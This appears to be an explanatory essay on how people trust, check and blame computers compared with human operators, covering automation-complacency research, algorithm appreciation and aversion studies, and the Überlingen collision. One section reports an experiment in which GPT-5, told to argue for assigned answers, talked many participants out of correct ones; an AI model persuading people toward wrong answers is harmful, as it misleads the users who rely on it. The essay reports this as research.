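# Trust in computers and in human operators: reliance, complacency and blame for accidents

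## The two claims, and where they come from

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long studied how far people trust automated equipment and how closely they watch it. Legal scholars and moral psychologists study a related question, which is who should answer for the harm when the equipment fails. Two claims about computers relate to both areas of research. The first is that people accept what a computer tells them with less checking than they would give a person's word. The second is that people treat an accident differently when a computer caused it than when a person did.

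Two imaginary railway accidents make the claims easier to examine. In the first, a signaller forgets that a train is standing on the line beyond a station and sets the signal behind it to green, so another train runs into it. In the second, the software that works the signals lacks a piece of data and shows green while the line is occupied, without any action by a signaller, and again a train hits the one ahead. The speeds, wreckage and injuries are the same in both. Software faults of this kind do occur. The magazine Rail Engineer reported that at Milton Keynes in 2008, a driver waiting to leave the station saw the signal turn green for a moment with a train visible ahead, because a design error had left out some computer data.

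"Caused by a computer" is shorthand for a mistake that people made earlier, in an office. Somebody left the data out, somebody else failed to notice, and the error stayed in the system. In the other accident, a person on duty that day made the mistake. Both drivers obeyed a green light, and neither could tell from the cab whether a person or a program had set it. So the claim about checking has to concern people who know which of the two they are relying on, such as a signaller who sees on a screen that the line is clear, compared with one who hears it from a colleague.

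The claim about checking will be called the reliance claim here, and the claim about treatment the accident claim. Put together, they make an argument:

1. People check a computer's output less than they would check the same statement from a person.
2. An error that nobody checks is more likely to end in harm.
3. So, for the same rate of error, computers' mistakes will cause more accidents than people's mistakes.
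4. When an accident comes, people respond to what caused it as well as to the damage it did.
5. Accidents that do the same damage deserve the same response, unless some other difference between them matters.

It follows that people hold computers and human beings to different standards, both before and after an accident, and should give a reason for doing so. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "for the same rate of error". If the software errs a tenth as often as the signaller, it may be sensible to check it less, and the total harm may still be lower. The last premise is a moral claim, so experiments can't settle it.

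The accident claim also leaves open which of the two accidents is treated more harshly, and its two versions differ on this. In the intolerance version, people tolerate less from computers. The railway suspends one person after the signaller's mistake and runs trains the next morning, but after the software fault it stops every line that uses the program. In the escape version, the computer's accident goes unpunished. The signaller may lose a job or face prosecution, while the software is corrected and the newspapers name nobody. Both versions could be true of the same railway, since the first concerns what happens to the system and the second what happens to the people around it. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and an argument that switches between them will seem better supported than it is.

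### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The worry behind both claims is older than the experiments on them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out part of it in a *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that people cannot always intervene in a machine's work just because they built it. A machine may work so much faster than its makers that they understand what it did only after it has finished, and their criticism is then "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and braked.

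An off switch helps only if the person supervising the machine learns in time that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine with a patient who has locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no signal about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

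This supports something weaker than the reliance claim, which is about people who could check the software but don't bother. Wiener was describing people who are unable to check, such as a signaller who cannot follow the software in the time available and will leave it unchecked no matter how little they trust it. If an experiment gives its subjects too little time or information, its results can't show whether they were unable to check or didn't bother.

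Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to the question of willingness. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It searched a sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted some of the parts into a stock reply. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by dropping the opening words and swapping the pronouns, although nothing in the program represented hatred or people. Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing of the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, and a user can make the same assumption about the program.

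Some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that no human was typing the replies. Weizenbaum concluded that the credibility of machine output to human beings "demands investigation", because people were increasingly basing important decisions on it. The person who reads the output and bears final responsibility has to judge whether to believe it, and ELIZA showed that a very simple program can create an illusion of understanding.

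In 1962, before he wrote ELIZA, Weizenbaum published a short article on a program that played the board game gomoku. He suggested, sardonically, that anyone who wrote an "intelligent" program could measure their success by multiplying the share of observers fooled by the time it took them to catch on. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, uses such passages and an outline in Weizenbaum's archive to argue that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret machines. One experiment he had in mind, but never ran, was to make the program worse by degrees and find the point at which users stopped believing in it.

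The reliance claim is that people give more credit to what they know is a machine than they give to other people. ELIZA has a weakness as evidence for this, because users who took the program for a person were giving it the credit they give to people. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same advice and tell one that it came from a computer and the other that it came from a person.

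Six years later, Weizenbaum took up the question of blame in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the classic statement of the escape version of the accident claim. He discussed the huge programs on which governments and armed forces had come to depend, including the target selection systems used in Vietnam. Teams wrote such programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use, so no single person or small group could understand them. Decisions followed rules that nobody could state or safely change, since any large alteration was likely to stop the program working at all. In these conditions, he wrote, "responsibility has altogether evaporated", and no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says".

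Weizenbaum's reasoning depends on authorship. His father used to settle matters by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine a human author and disagree. Some programs also allowed this kind of disagreement. A user who doubted a result from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory, unless the program contained an error. Other programs were patchworks of programming tricks, with no theory behind them and, in any useful sense, no author.

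By that test, signalling software is an awkward example for the escape version. Anyone can state that it must never show green towards an occupied line, and people could identify the cause of the fault at Milton Keynes. In the same essay, Weizenbaum also holds the computer scientist responsible for his actions "like everyone else", and cites a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971. His remark about evaporated responsibility describes what institutions allow to happen and is a poor guide to who ought to be held responsible.

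Rosenberg (1980) linked the two claims in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. It argued that people who depend on a system too complex to understand must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. In Rosenberg's view, most accept it, and their reliance becomes unjustified trust. Their sense of responsibility then weakens, because a system that has grown piece by piece has no author to hold to account. If Rosenberg is right, computers escape blame because people stopped checking them. But people can sometimes check a computer without redoing its work. A railway signaller who doubts the screen, for example, can telephone the driver.

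### Trust, reliance and calibration

Later researchers needed more precise terms, especially to separate what people feel about a machine from what they do with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: someone's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the person or machine says or does, with or without checking it. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes reliance only if circumstances permit. An operator (the person who runs or supervises a machine, such as a driver or a signaller) may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

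Other researchers follow a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects this to the definition of trust as an attitude by proposing that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive, which results in the willingness. Under either definition, trust is distinct from reliance. The reliance claim is about checking, though people state it as a claim about trust, so a survey in which people say they trust computers more would not establish it. And if checking is slow or tiresome, a low rate of checking would not prove high trust.

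Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the person or machine is. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also say trust has poor resolution when it barely changes after the machine becomes much better or worse. It has low specificity when people trust or distrust a whole system regardless of differences between its parts. For example, if missing data at one junction makes the public lose faith in every signal in the country, the public's trust has low specificity, unless the other junctions have the same fault and the loss of faith is justified.

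Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the corresponding errors of behaviour. Over-use, which they call misuse, is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Under-use, or disuse, is neglecting automation that would help, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. False alarms are a common cause of under-use, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a railway warning system never misses an obstruction and gives a false alarm on one in a hundred clear stretches of line. If one stretch in a thousand has an obstruction, train drivers will hear about ten false alarms for every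 true one and will soon start ignoring the warnings.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, note that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much. But over-use means relying on a machine more than is warranted, whereas the reliance claim compares reliance on a machine with reliance on a person. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* believed a broken instrument for a day, but they might have believed a confused navigator for just as long. Accidents in which people failed to watch a machine are therefore weaker evidence for the reliance claim than they seem.

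### Trusting more and forgiving less

The reliance claim fits the escape version of the accident claim, because people who defer to a machine before a crash may keep deferring to it afterward. It is harder to reconcile with the intolerance version. People usually give those they trust the benefit of the doubt, so if they trust computers more than each other, it is unclear why they would forgive computers less.

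One possibility is that trust in computers starts high and breaks easily. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg (1999) distinguish the credibility people give a computer because of general assumptions from the credibility it gains or loses as they use it. They reviewed the experiments of the time and concluded that even small errors disproportionately reduce a computer's credibility. Users who stop believing a product tend to stop using it, so it has no chance to regain credibility with them. But in one experiment, people did not dismiss a car navigation system even when its error rate was as high as 30%.

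Lee and See offer a reason why such trust might be brittle. People can base trust on performance (what the machine or person has done so far), process (how it works) or purpose (what it is for, or what the person intends). Research on human relationships suggests that trust based on someone's motives survives better than trust based on reliable performance alone. Colleagues who know that the signaller is conscientious may still think so after the mistake. A passenger who trusts the signalling software probably does so only because it has worked until now, and a collision removes that reason.

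The two claims may also contradict each other less than they appear to, because they involve different people. Signallers and drivers rely on the software. The people who decide whether to forgive an accident are mostly passengers, ministers and judges, who may never have trusted the software.

One of the two claims may be false. Researchers had often written that people were "in awe" of computers and believed them over human beings, but when Tseng and Fogg looked for evidence of this, they found nothing solid. The studies that tested it directly had found computers no more credible than human experts, and in some cases less credible.

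## Whether people follow a computer's advice more readily than a person's

Since Tseng and Fogg's review, psychologists have tested the reliance claim many times, often with an experiment that compares two labels. A participant makes an estimate, such as the weight of a man in a photograph. The experimenter then offers advice, telling half the participants that it came from a computer and the other half that it came from a person. Both groups see the same number, so if one group's final estimates move further toward it, the label must be the reason.

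### Weight of advice

Researchers score the result with a measure called weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a participant moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 60, hears advice of 80 and settles on 70. The weight given to the advice is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. A few people overshoot the advice, and researchers usually score them as 1. A few others move away from it and are usually scored as 0.

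Someone with a high score, meaning that they give advice a lot of weight, isn't necessarily gullible. If the participant's and adviser's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final estimate gives the advice a weight of P / (P + A), where P is the variance of the participant's errors (their average squared size) and A is the variance of the adviser's. The best weight is therefore 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and 0.75 if the participant's errors have three times the variance of the adviser's. People typically move only 30–35% of the way toward advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), and their estimates are less accurate as a result.

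The reliance claim covers both accepting advice and checking it, but weight of advice measures only acceptance. In most of these experiments, participants had no way to check the advice. For example, they could not weigh the man whose weight they were estimating from a photograph. A higher weight of advice for computers would therefore support only part of the claim.

### When the computer label helps

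In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the experimenters could truthfully describe it either as the average of other people's estimates or as the output of an algorithm that had processed them. They used the same method with forecasts of songs' positions in the American charts and with predictions of how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another.

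| Task | Participants | Weight of advice "from an algorithm" | Weight of advice "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting song positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a man's weight (repeat at a university) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for people's tendency to give advice more weight when they think it comes from a computer rather than a person. When 119 researchers in the field predicted the result of the romantic attraction task, they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the advice labelled as human, by 0.14 on average.

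Earlier studies had also produced similar results. Logg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and two co-authors, in which people agreed with the same argument about a logic problem more often when it came from an "expert system" (a program that applies specialists' rules) than from a human. A year later, Dijkstra reported that people kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes.

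The computer label may work simply as a sign of quality, which would weaken what looks like good support for the reliance claim. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering about 17,000 people. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The computer label added 12 to 16 percentage points in Logg's experiments, about as much as a positive description adds. In the university repeat, the alternative to the algorithm was a single fellow participant, and it is reasonable to prefer a calculation to one stranger's guess.

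People don't always follow a computer's advice more readily than a person's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examined data that Vodrahalli and three co-authors published in 2022. Participants stated a belief, received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and then revised the belief. Their revisions were similar under both labels.

### What a visible mistake does

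Logg's participants gave their final answers without finding out how good the advice was. People who use a computer every day do find out, at least sometimes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied what happens when they do. In their first study, 361 people took the role of a business school admissions officer. They read details from past applications and forecast each student's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

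The experimenters first split the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. The second made 15 forecasts themselves and also saw the results. The third did both, and the fourth did neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10 in the next stage.

The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, yet people who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not make them less willing to rely on their own judgment in the same way. The pattern held in two online studies, in which 410 and 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers. The model's errors in those studies were only about half as large as the participants'.

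Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Four of the studies also included people who had never seen the model perform. In three of those four, even people who had seen the model outperform the human were reliably less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

Dietvorst and colleagues used the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to turn away from a computer's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes. The term now covers any case in which people give a computer's advice less weight than the same or worse advice from a person. Despite the name, the studies did not find a general dislike of algorithms. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are therefore compatible, because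 people start by favoring the computer and lose that preference after they see it make mistakes.

Part of the effect may arise because people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a model's. In most of the studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. In the last one, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study. Seeing the stranger's errors lowered their confidence in the stranger, which had not reliably happened in the earlier studies. They still turned against the model after watching it, so indulgence toward oneself can't explain the whole effect. These results are relevant to a signaller choosing between a screen and a colleague, who is also judging another person's mistakes and not their own.

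### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A common explanation, which Dzindolet and colleagues helped to develop, is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. They expect a colleague to make occasional mistakes, so one mistake does little to reduce their trust, but a machine's error surprises them and they remember it. This would explain why people at first follow a computer's advice more readily than a person's, and why they suddenly lose that preference after seeing the computer make a mistake.

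The explanation that people expect computers to be almost never wrong fails if taken literally. Advice that is almost never wrong deserves a weight close to 1, but Logg's participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight between 0.37 and 0.50. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at between 3.0 and 3.8 on average, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"). People who expected near-perfect forecasts would have given higher ratings.

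People may choose a human over a computer partly because they expect the computer to do better and lose confidence in it when it also makes mistakes. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies that tested this, from 3.04 to 2.49 in the admissions study, and ended up about level with confidence in the human. But lost confidence doesn't fully explain the choice, because most people with equal confidence in the two bet on the human, rather than splitting about evenly between them.

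People may stop relying on a program after an error because they expect it to repeat the mistake. A program usually will give the same wrong answer when given the same inputs, while a person may learn. Dietvorst and colleagues list the supposed inability of algorithms to learn among the reasons that earlier writers had proposed with little evidence. Expecting a repeated mistake would be an excellent reason to stop relying on signalling software with missing data after one error, but it's a poor reason to abandon the admissions model, which was wrong because nobody can predict careers very precisely from an application form.

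A visible mistake lowers trust in a computer, often by more than the same mistake lowers trust in a person, but people don't always stop using the computer. Dijkstra found that people still preferred an expert system after it had made errors, and Tseng and Fogg's review describes an error-prone car navigation system that people did not dismiss.

### Cadets, the public and unidentified aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university, drawn from a nine-country survey in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. A teammate, either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", then recommended an answer, and participants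 could keep their own or switch. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

The AI label made almost no difference. Members of the public switched 12.1% of the time after advice from the AI and 11.1% after advice from the analyst, while cadets switched 6.5% and 6.1% of the time. Neither gap was statistically significant. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). If these people followed a computer's advice more readily than a person's, the label should have mattered most.

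In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Even so, the public followed wrong advice from the AI, which researchers call a commission error, in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it in an estimated 18.2% of trials and the cadets in 8.3%.

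Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that West Point's training explains the difference. The groups also differed in skill. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice and little ability to check it. The gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly.

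The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than blind acceptance. That figure is probably too high. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 702 participants, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round, there would be only about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the participant. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right. If so, it counted people who kept a correct answer as having rejected the advice.

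### Advice from chatbots

Chatbots can argue for their advice, so they are hard to compare with a number labelled as a computer's or a person's. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments. Participants answered two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. In the last experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, or another participant. Both were told to argue for an assigned answer, which might be wrong.

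GPT-5's partners ended up with the assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers' partners. The gap was wider in the first conversation when the adviser disagreed with the participant (83% against 50%), before any adviser had a track record.

The experimenters never told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, which weakens what looks like the strongest support yet for the reliance claim. Afterward, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 said it was an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they had been talking to a machine. This second group provides a small, accidental test of the label, since they all had human advisers and differed only in what they believed. Their beliefs made no detectable difference to how often they were persuaded (51% and 47%).

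So GPT-5's advantage probably came from its messages, which were about four times as long as the human ones. Another of the experiments supports this. On the last question, which participants had already answered correctly with great confidence, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. A conversation with the language model changed 42% of their answers. A message from "The LLM Assistant" that gave the wrong answer without reasons changed 17%.

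Jones and colleagues also tested how an adviser's past mistakes affect its persuasiveness. In the experiment with human advisers, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. GPT-5 persuaded people over 90% of the time on the fifth question if it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, but only 55% of the time if it had been right in half of them. For human advisers, the same difference in record lowered the rate only from 51% to 45%. As in the study of admissions forecasts, mistakes reduced the machine's influence more than the human's. Even so, GPT-5 with a mixed record was still about as persuasive as a human adviser who had been right every time.

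A mistake can affect users' trust only if they learn of it. Two earlier experiments with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, ended with a question on which participants had little confidence. When participants had been told the right answers along the way, the model persuaded 61% of them if it had been wrong four times in a row and 95% if it had been right four times. When they had not been told the answers, the rates were 89% and 90%. Similarly, a signaller whose screen has shown false information without consequences has no reason yet to trust the screen less.

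### Tasks, experts and stakes

Individual studies have found both preferences, so researchers have used meta-analysis, which pools many studies, to find out why the results differ. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to individual circumstances. People favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, when both conditions held, and favored humans by 0.50 otherwise. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu says that people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but prefer a human for therapy and job interviews because they want someone who can recognize their individual circumstances.

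By this rule, people should favor computers for railway signalling, because deciding whether a line is clear requires keeping track of trains, not tailoring decisions to individuals. But *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI from about 76,000 people, found especially negative responses in transport and public safety. It also found the most negative responses to AI with a body, whereas Qin, Lu and colleagues found that people favored physical robots more than disembodied algorithms.

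Findings about transport may differ because they come from different groups. Consumers are passengers, who care about their safety and have never used a signalling screen, while signallers use one all day and know how often it is right. The consumer analysis found only a modest aversion overall (0.21 standard deviations), and it was smaller in more realistic studies. In recent years it had nearly disappeared from judgments of competence and performance, so older experiments may overstate how much people now doubt a computer's ability.

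How people rate advice can also differ from whether they follow it. A meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found no significant difference between human and AI advice when people only evaluated it. When they had to decide whether to follow the advice, they preferred the human's, though less so if the matter had little personal relevance. Qin, Lu and colleagues likewise found that people showed more appreciation of AI in their attitudes than in their behavior.

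Experts are usually less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues gave some of their tasks to national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, and these experts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The West Point cadets also switched less often than the public, but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference. Experts have more confidence in their own judgment, often with good reason, and researchers can mistake this confidence for distrust of computers if participants are choosing between a computer's advice and their own opinion. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's.

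The way people are paid can have a similar effect. In one of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within five, and others according to their average error. The easier target made people less likely to choose the model. They were no less confident in the model than the other groups, but they were more confident in themselves.

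Even a real preference for human advice need not be an error. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that people don't uniformly distrust algorithms or defer to them, and notes that some resistance to AI comes from principles such as a concern for dignity. Such principles may matter in a hospital or a hiring office, but it's hard to see which one would lead a signaller to prefer a colleague's report on whether a track is empty to a computer's more reliable one.

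### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, an airliner carrying Russian schoolchildren to Spain collided with a DHL cargo jet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a cockpit computer that exchanges data with the one on the other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *To Err Is Human* (Johnson, 2002), an essay published in the New York Times two weeks after the crash, gives an early account. The computer instructed the Russian crew to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller, who was handling five aircraft alone while a colleague took a break, told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew appears to have followed its own computer's instruction to descend.

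When a computer and a person gave the Russian crew contradictory orders, the crew believed the person, which is the opposite of what the reliance claim predicts. They did so although pilots learn to treat the system's commands as almost sacrosanct. An airport safety consultant quoted by Johnson said pilots tend to listen to controllers because they "know that a person wants to keep them safe". In Lee and See's terms, this is trust based on purpose, which can survive doubts about performance. The crew also had to act on the advice with their own lives at stake, and the marketing meta-analysis found the strongest preference for humans under those conditions.

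But this was only one decision, made in very little time, and we can't use it to separate the effect of the adviser being human from the effect of a live voice on the radio. The two crews also faced different choices. Johnson mentions no order from the controller to the cargo jet, so its pilots may have had only the computer to follow. Their obedience therefore doesn't show that they trusted computers more than the Russians did.

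The collision alarm at the controller's center was off for maintenance, so he had no computer warning to weigh against his own judgment. In the air, the danger came from the combination of the two crews' choices. TCAS had instructed the cargo jet to descend on the assumption that the airliner would climb. Once the Russian crew followed the controller instead, the cargo crew flew toward the airliner by following TCAS.

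## Failing to watch a reliable machine: automation complacency

The experiments on advice could show little about checking. Human factors researchers have studied checking in another setting, where a machine does a job on its own and a person has to notice when it goes wrong. For example, a railway signaller may watch a screen while a program sets each train's route from the timetable, and step in on the rare occasions when it sets the wrong one.

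Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its known reliability warrants. The term describes this behaviour, not a flaw of character as in ordinary speech. It differs from boredom, because a bored signaller may still look at the screen as often as the job requires. It also differs from fatigue, which impairs all of a person's work, including work by hand, whereas complacency affects only the automated task. Trust does not determine how often someone checks either. A signaller may trust the system completely but check it every ten minutes because the rule book says so, or distrust it but be too busy answering the telephone to check it.

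The word "warrants" makes the definition hard to apply, because someone has to decide how much checking is enough. The best-known experiment on complacency did not settle that.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants manually performed a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

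The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. In one condition, reliability stayed either low or high. In the other, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it changed. But when watching the systems was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

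Boredom does not easily explain the single-task result, because watching gauges with nothing else to do is duller than watching them while flying. The result also shows that participants could see the failures. Norbert Wiener had worried about supervisors who cannot check a machine in time, but these participants were able to check in time and often failed to do so when they had other work.

The effect of constant reliability is harder to explain. On average, the changing routine was about as reliable as the two constant ones taken together, so people who matched their checking to average reliability should have done about equally well in both conditions. Perhaps people have more reason to keep watching a machine when they can see its reliability rise and fall.

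Nobody in the experiment had a human colleague to watch, so it did not test the reliance claim itself.

### Attention as the explanation

Seventeen years later, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that had followed and explained complacency by how people divide their attention. It occurs when people have several tasks and the ones they do by hand compete with the automated one for attention. Neglecting a manual task quickly has visible results, but people can neglect the automated task for a long time before anything goes wrong, because the machine is usually right.

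Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. If a signaller's machine rarely fails, extra practice mostly means more hours in which looking elsewhere did no harm. They treat the habit of following a machine's wrong advice as a related failure that also depends on attention.

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has worked on this problem for decades, uses a model that predicts where operators will look. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, gives it roughly as

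chance of looking at a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly the display catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving the eyes to it. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to happen there, and value is the importance of the task it serves. The model implies that people will rarely look at a display, such as a warning light, that is off to one side and seldom changes, even if they think it is important.

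### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the experiment, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, put most of the blame on designers. In *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, she described designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for the machine to fail and take over when it does.

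People are bad at watching a reliable machine. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, and concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can replace some of this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers may require the operator to write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even a fully attentive operator can't follow a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

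Taking over is harder still because operators of automated plants get little practice at running them by hand. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings above and below the target. These skills fade with disuse, so someone who was an expert before automation may now be a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and by then something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

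Her half-hour limit reflects an inability to keep paying attention, whereas the complacency in the 1993 experiment was a decision, perhaps not a conscious one, to pay attention to something else. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that the inability is universal, since attention lapses even in soldiers and experienced meditators. Sharpe thinks relying on training or willpower is futile and would redesign the work instead. That may be right about long night shifts, but an inability to sustain attention doesn't explain the 1993 results, because people did the same monitoring well when they had nothing else to do.

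People sometimes choose to take over from the machine. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### When it is rational not to check

Around 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several displays to watch can't watch them all at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the wrong display when a fault appears. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the operator checked less often.

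Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 uses on average, a missed failure costs $500, and a check costs $1 and always catches a failure. Over 1,000 uses, an operator who always checks spends $1,000, while one who never checks loses $500 on average. Never checking is cheaper, but an operator who never checks will miss every failure and would therefore look as complacent as possible in an experiment that counted only misses.

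A check is worth making if the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of missing it is greater than the cost of the check. Small changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Chance of failure | Cost of missing it | Expected loss that a check prevents | Worth a check costing 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

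The second row could describe a colleague who makes ten times as many mistakes as the machine. An operator who always checks the colleague and never checks the machine is applying the same rule to both. So even if people check computers less than they check each other, they may be holding both to the same standard.

The third row is closer to the situation on a railway, where a missed failure can kill people. When the potential harm is that great, not checking makes sense only if the machine fails less than once in a million occasions. Some signalling equipment may be that reliable, but the operator would need to know that it is.

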